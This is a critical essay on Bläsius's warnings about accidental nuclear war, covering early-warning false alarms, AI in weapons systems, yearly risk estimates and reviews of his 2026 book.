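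Three of the guests are politicians, from the three parties that governed Germany at the time. The Social Democrat Hans-Peter Bartels, a former parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces, called his chapter "Keine Entwarnung" (no all-clear), which is close to the editors' message. Keul's chapter is titled "Mehr Aufklärung und Transparenz" (more "Aufklärung" and transparency). "Aufklärung" can mean either informing the public or military reconnaissance, and more of either would help with alarms that states keep secret. The Free Democrat Alexander Müller wrote on the "dangers and opportunities" of AI, a more balanced heading than the editors' title, which mentions only threats.

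Wolfgang Richter, a security researcher at SWP who came to the subject from arms control, contributed the longest chapter in the book, 16 pages on options for preventing an accidental nuclear war. *Zukunft der nuklearen Rüstungskontrolle* (Richter 2020), a submission to the Bundestag, had warned that the nuclear order was in crisis, with the race for better weapons speeding up while the agreements that limited them eroded. His warning supports the editors' claim that the danger is growing, but for political reasons that have little to do with computers.

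Richter had also taken a position on nuclear sharing that is hard to reconcile with the letters Bläsius signed. *Abschreckung und nukleare Teilhabe* (Glatz, Major et al. 2020), which Richter co-wrote, describes alliance solidarity as a cornerstone of stability in Europe that Germany must not endanger. Keul, by contrast, rejected deterrence altogether. The editors had therefore brought together people who disagreed about whether Germany should take part in nuclear deterrence at all. A reader can accept the warning about false alarms without taking a side on this.

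### Is the fear exaggerated?

Many German experts thought in 2022 that the public was too afraid. Ralph Rotte (2022) made this objection in the title of a blog post on 7 May, *Die übertriebene Angst vor dem Atomkrieg* (the exaggerated fear of nuclear war). Rothacher, in *Putin's nuclear weapons talk is a bluff, but one with significant consequences*, argues that Putin was bluffing but greatly damaged international relations. In Ukrinform's *Putin knows that using nuclear weapons would cost him dearly*, the security expert Karl-Heinz Kamp considers Russian use of nuclear weapons unlikely because Moscow knows how painful the response would be. Kamp relies on the same principle that Staack and colleagues quote, that whoever shoots first dies second. Ulrich Kühn of the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH called the danger of escalation "extremely low, but not zero", according to IFSH's *What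 is the risk of nuclear escalation in Ukraine?*.

Some of these experts also think that the fear itself does harm. SWP's *Chronologie der Nukleardrohungen Russlands im Krieg gegen die Ukraine* lists about twenty statements and actions by which Russian leaders hinted at nuclear use between mid-February and the end of April 2022. Moscow apparently believed that frightened voters would question their governments' support for Ukraine, and the visible anxiety suggested that this was partly working. Horovitz and Wachs also worry that, in the longer term, Europe and the global security order could become less stable if Russia can successfully wage a conventional war behind a nuclear shield.

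Others replied that nobody could be so sure. Neue Entspannungspolitik's *Putins Atom-Drohungen sind ernst zu nehmen*, an article that favours both supporting Ukraine and being open to talks with Moscow, advises readers to take the threats very seriously and not to trust supposed experts who claim they can predict Putin's behaviour. Staack belonged to a study group of German scientists that returned to the question that October. VDW's *Zur Debatte um den Einsatz von Atomwaffen im Ukraine-Krieg* (2022) asks in its subtitle whether the war was a Cuban missile crisis in slow motion.

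Most of this dispute concerns deliberate use, and the experts who expected none have so far been right, but that doesn't settle the question of accidents. Even a bluff can lead the other side's crews to expect an attack. In the Bayes example, that expectation is enough to give an alarm that everyone would otherwise ignore an even chance of being real. Years without nuclear use are therefore weak evidence about false alarms, unless one knows how many occurred and how close anyone came to believing them.

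The objection is stronger against the passages on sanctions and arms deliveries. Staack and colleagues name both as possible steps towards disaster without discussing what might follow if the West held back, and a reader could easily conclude that helping Ukraine is too dangerous. They don't draw that conclusion themselves, and the contact between generals that they recommend is possible without withholding any weapons from Ukraine.

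## The warning for general readers and how it has been received

In December 2024 Bläsius made his case to readers with no technical training in a four-page article for *AUSDRUCK*, the magazine of the research group Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI). He uses no formulas and mostly takes real incidents and asks what would have happened if one detail had been different.

He does this twice with the alarm that Petrov dismissed on 26 September 1983. Six weeks later, from 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that simulated a nuclear war. Bläsius thinks that Petrov would have found it harder to assume a mistake if the alarm had come during those days. The number of missiles reported was also a matter of luck. Sunlight pushed the satellite's readings over a threshold five times in several minutes, and each time the system reported a launch. This could have happened only once,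 or it could have happened every second, producing a hundred or more reports. Petrov had thought five missiles too few for a real attack, but with a hundred he would presumably have had to act differently.

Bläsius concludes that humanity's survival can depend on coincidences that nobody can predict. The stories support a weaker claim, that such coincidences can affect how hard a false alarm is to recognize. Petrov would have found it harder to dismiss a hundred launches as a false alarm, but his other reasons for doubt would have remained, and American officers recognized a far larger apparent attack as false in June 1980.

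Bläsius imagines a Russian officer in Petrov's position today who knows that other countries have broken off many scientific, business and cultural ties with Russia because of the war in Ukraine. The officer might think, "Nobody wants anything to do with us, everyone hates us." This extends the argument about expectation in the Ukraine statement, where Staack and colleagues worried about sanctions heavy enough to threaten the Russian state. By the reasoning of the 2024 article, even a cancelled university partnership adds to the danger. This effect is hard to check, and the officer's training and radar data probably matter more. Still, contacts between scientists require few resources, so they would be worth keeping even if the effect were small.

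Bläsius also compares these coincidences with the ones behind everyday accidents, which usually harm only the people nearby. This comparison and the one with a risky driver in the Ukraine statement make the danger easy to picture. But insurers can use past road accidents to work out how often they happen, and nobody can do that for accidental nuclear war, because it has never happened.

In the rest of the article, Bläsius warns that a human with the last word may only appear to be in control. People trust a program more each time it is right, and an officer who wrongly overrules it may have to answer for the mistake. He suggests that giving the officer information the program lacks might help. He also opposes the plan to station new missiles in Germany. A state that receives an alarm can't tell which missiles are coming or whether they carry nuclear warheads, so it has to assume the worst.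 The better its opponent's missiles are, the sooner it has to consider launch on warning.

### The book of 2026

*Künstliche Intelligenz und Krieg* (artificial intelligence and war), published by Springer on 24 February 2026, covers much more than missile warning. The publisher's description, reproduced on the bookselling site AbeBooks, begins with the effects of AI on every area of life and the possibility of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans. It mentions nuclear weapons later, as an example of where unreliable automatic decisions could have grave consequences.

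According to Marischka, the chapters on older forms of AI read in places like an accessible textbook, but the explanations stop at neural networks, the technology behind today's systems. Bläsius writes that he will not explain how these work and refers readers to the internet, with footnotes to German Wikipedia and other sources. His older argument holds without that explanation, because poor data are a problem for any program. His newer warnings are about generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and readers have to take more of them on trust.

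The most detailed of these warnings concerns what Bläsius calls a "flash war" on the internet. In this scenario, someone uses an AI system to carry out a cyberattack. Other AI systems that interact with it detect and imitate the attack, and still others respond, until the attacks escalate faster than people can intervene. He adds that cyberweapons, unlike ammunition, don't run out, and that small groups or even individuals could start such a chain. He concedes that current systems may not yet be capable of this but thinks that could change very soon. Marischka notes that a few weeks after the book came out, it became known that the American company Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model that finds weaknesses in software very quickly. This supports the part of the warning about finding weaknesses, but it is not evidence that AI systems would copy each other's attacks.

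Bläsius thinks engineers could build autonomous weapons to hit more accurately and harm fewer bystanders. But he again objects to the risk of chain reactions, this time between fully autonomous weapons on opposing sides, and to an arms race that could lead from small attack drones to uncrewed submarines and aircraft carrying nuclear weapons.

Bläsius describes predictions about superintelligence with two of his oldest terms, "vague" and "uncertain". He calls them vague because they give only rough periods and leave open what would count as superintelligence, and uncertain because nobody can state how probable they are. He claims only that superintelligence is not impossible and that it could contribute to human extinction. Since every step towards it brings large benefits, he sees nothing that would make developers stop.

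Bläsius also doubts that arms control can slow any of this down. People can copy software as often as they like and send it abroad in encrypted form. Systems that keep learning keep changing, so inspectors would have nothing fixed to inspect, and states can hardly control what private companies develop. His argument is persuasive for software but less so for the submarines and missiles that carry it, since inspectors can count those whatever programs they run.

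The doubt is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 article, in which Bläsius called for effective agreements on autonomous weapons, cyberspace and AI. If nobody can check whether such agreements are being kept, each government has to trust the others. That may be why he emphasizes trust between the major powers, but he is asking them to rely on it most in areas where they have the least reason to.

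### Is such a war certain to happen eventually?

Marischka begins his review with the boldest sentence in the book, in which Bläsius writes that an event is certain to happen eventually if its probability always stays above zero.

The simplest case supports him. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear war is *p* in every year and that the years are independent of one another. The chance of getting through *n* years without a war is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of at least one war is:

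1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At 1% a year this comes to 63% in a century, and at 0.38% to about 32%. For any fixed *p* above zero, the result approaches 100% over time.

But "above zero" is a weaker condition than "fixed", and it doesn't make the claim true. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, never reaching zero. The yearly risks add up to only 2%, and the chance that a war ever happens is just under that. War is certain only if the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit, as it does when the risk stays above some fixed level above zero, however low.

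Even certainty in this sense may mean little in practice. If the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the yearly risks add up without limit, so war is eventually certain. But the chance of war in the first century is only about 5%, and reaching 50% would take far longer than the present age of the universe.

Postponing a nuclear war is very valuable, but a reader who takes the sentence literally might see little point in contact between generals, or in any other measure short of abolishing nuclear weapons, because it would only postpone war. Cutting a constant risk from 1% to 0.5% a year lowers the chance of war in a century from 63% to 39% and doubles the average wait from 100 years to 200. A single improvement, such as a better hotline, leaves the risk at a new constant level. To keep the total risk small permanently, governments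 would have to keep reducing the annual risk fast enough.

Bläsius, however, has argued since 2021 that the risk is rising. If he is right, the risk will stay above some minimum level and his conclusion follows. The conclusion therefore depends on his forecast about weapons, crises and technology, which people can dispute, and the mathematics supports it less than it seems to.

### Estimates of the yearly risk

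Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) tried to calculate *p* for one kind of war, in which the United States or Russia wrongly concludes that the other is attacking and launches in response. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the chains of events that could lead to a disaster. According to a summary from IEET, an American institute on technology and ethics, the starting events include research rockets, faulty chips, wild animals and nuclear terrorism. They traced each event through the procedures for judging an alarm, using separate figures for calm and tense periods.

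In the appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett and colleagues list the data available to them. From 1977 to 1983, American commands held between 43 and 255 conferences a year to evaluate possible missile threats. At most two a year went on to the next level, and none is known ever to have reached the level at which the president would decide. For Russia, they count one rough equivalent of that last level. In 1995, a Norwegian research rocket looked like a submarine-launched missile, and Russian leaders decided not to strike.

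The model also includes the probability that a leader who faces such an alarm would launch. For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues start by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjust for the single case of 1995, which gives an average of one in three. They found no case during a crisis, so there they leave every value equally likely, with an average of one in two. We can learn very little about real leaders from these inputs, and they may well be too high, but it is hard to see what anyone could use instead.

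The median result was 0.9% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%, according to Rethink Priorities (2019), which also made its own estimate. For that, it combined historical evidence, expert surveys and forecasts, and counted deliberate wars as well as accidental ones. It estimated the risk at 1.1% a year for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia, but calls these figures "deceptively precise."

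| Estimate | Kind of war | Risk per year | Risk in a century, if constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree, 2013 | US–Russia, by mistake | 0.9% (0.02% to 7%) | about 60% (2% to over 99%) |
| Rethink Priorities, 2019 | US–Russia, any cause | 0.38% | about 32% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2019 | Any nuclear war | 1.1% | about 67% |

The first two rows look contradictory, since the risk of a war by mistake can't be larger than the risk of a war from any cause. Rethink Priorities reached the lower number, 0.38%, by averaging three figures for a war between the United States and Russia: the 0.9% from the fault tree, 0.24% from a 2015 survey of 50 security experts, and 0.01% from a group of forecasters in 2018 who looked only as far as 2021. Nearly four-fifths of the average comes from the fault tree, so the second estimate is hardly independent support for the first.

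The figure for any nuclear war has similar problems. One input is the historical rate of one war with nuclear weapons in 74 years, or about 1.4% a year. But that war was in 1945, when only the United States had such weapons and nobody could retaliate. Another input is a 2005 survey in which the median expert put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%. No attack occurred in that period, but that was the likely outcome even if the estimate was right.

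The width of the fault tree's interval also affects the century figures. If *p* is equally likely to be 0.02% or 2%, it averages about 1%, but the chance of a war in a century is 44%, compared with 63% if *p* were known to be 1%. Putting the average into the formula therefore overstates the century risk when the yearly risk is very uncertain.

Both estimates also predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In *Warum moderne Industriestaaten nur im Frieden überlebensfähig sind*, Bader and Moegling (2026) add that the New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, ended on 5 February 2026 without a successor. They expect this to raise the risk of war through miscalculation.

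The appendix by Barrett and colleagues is more useful to Bläsius for its account of procedures than for any percentage. They quote the American researcher Bruce Blair, who found that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, ground radar and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, the intelligence would already be positive, so a single false alarm from a satellite could be enough. The rules thus allowed expectation to influence the assessment of an alarm, as Bläsius argues. Blair also found that in a crisis NORAD would treat the unexplained failure of a sensor as a sign of attack. Hackers who switched off a radar could therefore have contributed to an alarm, which gives the warning about cyberattacks a firmer basis than the idea of a flash war does. However, these are Cold War procedures and may have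 changed since.

Barrett and colleagues also tested two remedies. Each country could keep its missile submarines further from the other's coast, which would give leaders more time, or lower its alert level part of the time. Both remedies reduced the risk in the model, but the researchers did not recommend either, because someone would first have to find out whether the change made a deliberate attack more likely.

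### Reviews and citations

Marischka's review, which IMI published on 22 June 2026, is friendly. He credits Bläsius with bringing back the awareness that things could go wrong at any time and then be over very quickly. Almost everyone had this awareness in the 1980s, he writes, but people now prefer to suppress it. He praises the plain language, the short summaries before each chapter and the sober view of how conflicts escalate. For him the central passage may be one near the end of the book, where Bläsius argues that confrontation and rising military budgets drive the race for military AI and make it unlikely that governments will regulate the technology in time.

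To Marischka, the book sometimes seems stuck in the same decade. Bläsius quotes mostly older men of high military or scientific rank and hardly anyone from social movements or feminist research on technology. Marischka also finds little about AI's energy use or about the power and ideology of the companies that build it. The gap on companies is more serious for the book's own argument, since Bläsius gives the independence of private companies as a reason why arms control will fail. Marischka also complains about repetition, a structure in which readers can get lost, and "adventurous" commas, and he hopes a second edition will fix some of this.

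He accepts the sentence about probabilities above zero without question, admires its mathematical authority, and applies it to superintelligence too, where nobody has even a rough value for *p*. He also goes further than the passages he quotes, calling military AI ultimately more dangerous than nuclear weapons because a better world could at least dismantle the weapons.

Marischka writes for the magazine that printed Bläsius's article in 2024, and others who have taken up the project's work have similar connections. The editors of FIfF-Kommunikation (2021) introduced Bläsius and Siekmann's article as proof that nothing had changed since 1984, when fear of automatic early-warning systems in Europe was a main reason for founding their association. Klaus Moegling, a retired political scientist, wrote an article on AI and war with Bläsius for the Canadian *Peace Magazine* in 2024. Moegling cites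 that article in a 2026 opinion piece he wrote with Rolf Bader, a former army officer who later managed the German section of the doctors' peace organisation IPPNW.

Bader and Moegling share Bläsius's objection to new American missiles in Germany, though they point out that Russia has nuclear-capable missiles in Kaliningrad, about 500 kilometres from Berlin. They also cite the short English article of 2021 for the claim that building AI into nuclear weapons systems clearly raises the risk of accidental war. This claim is firmer than Bläsius and Siekmann's cautious comparison of human and machine judgment that year.
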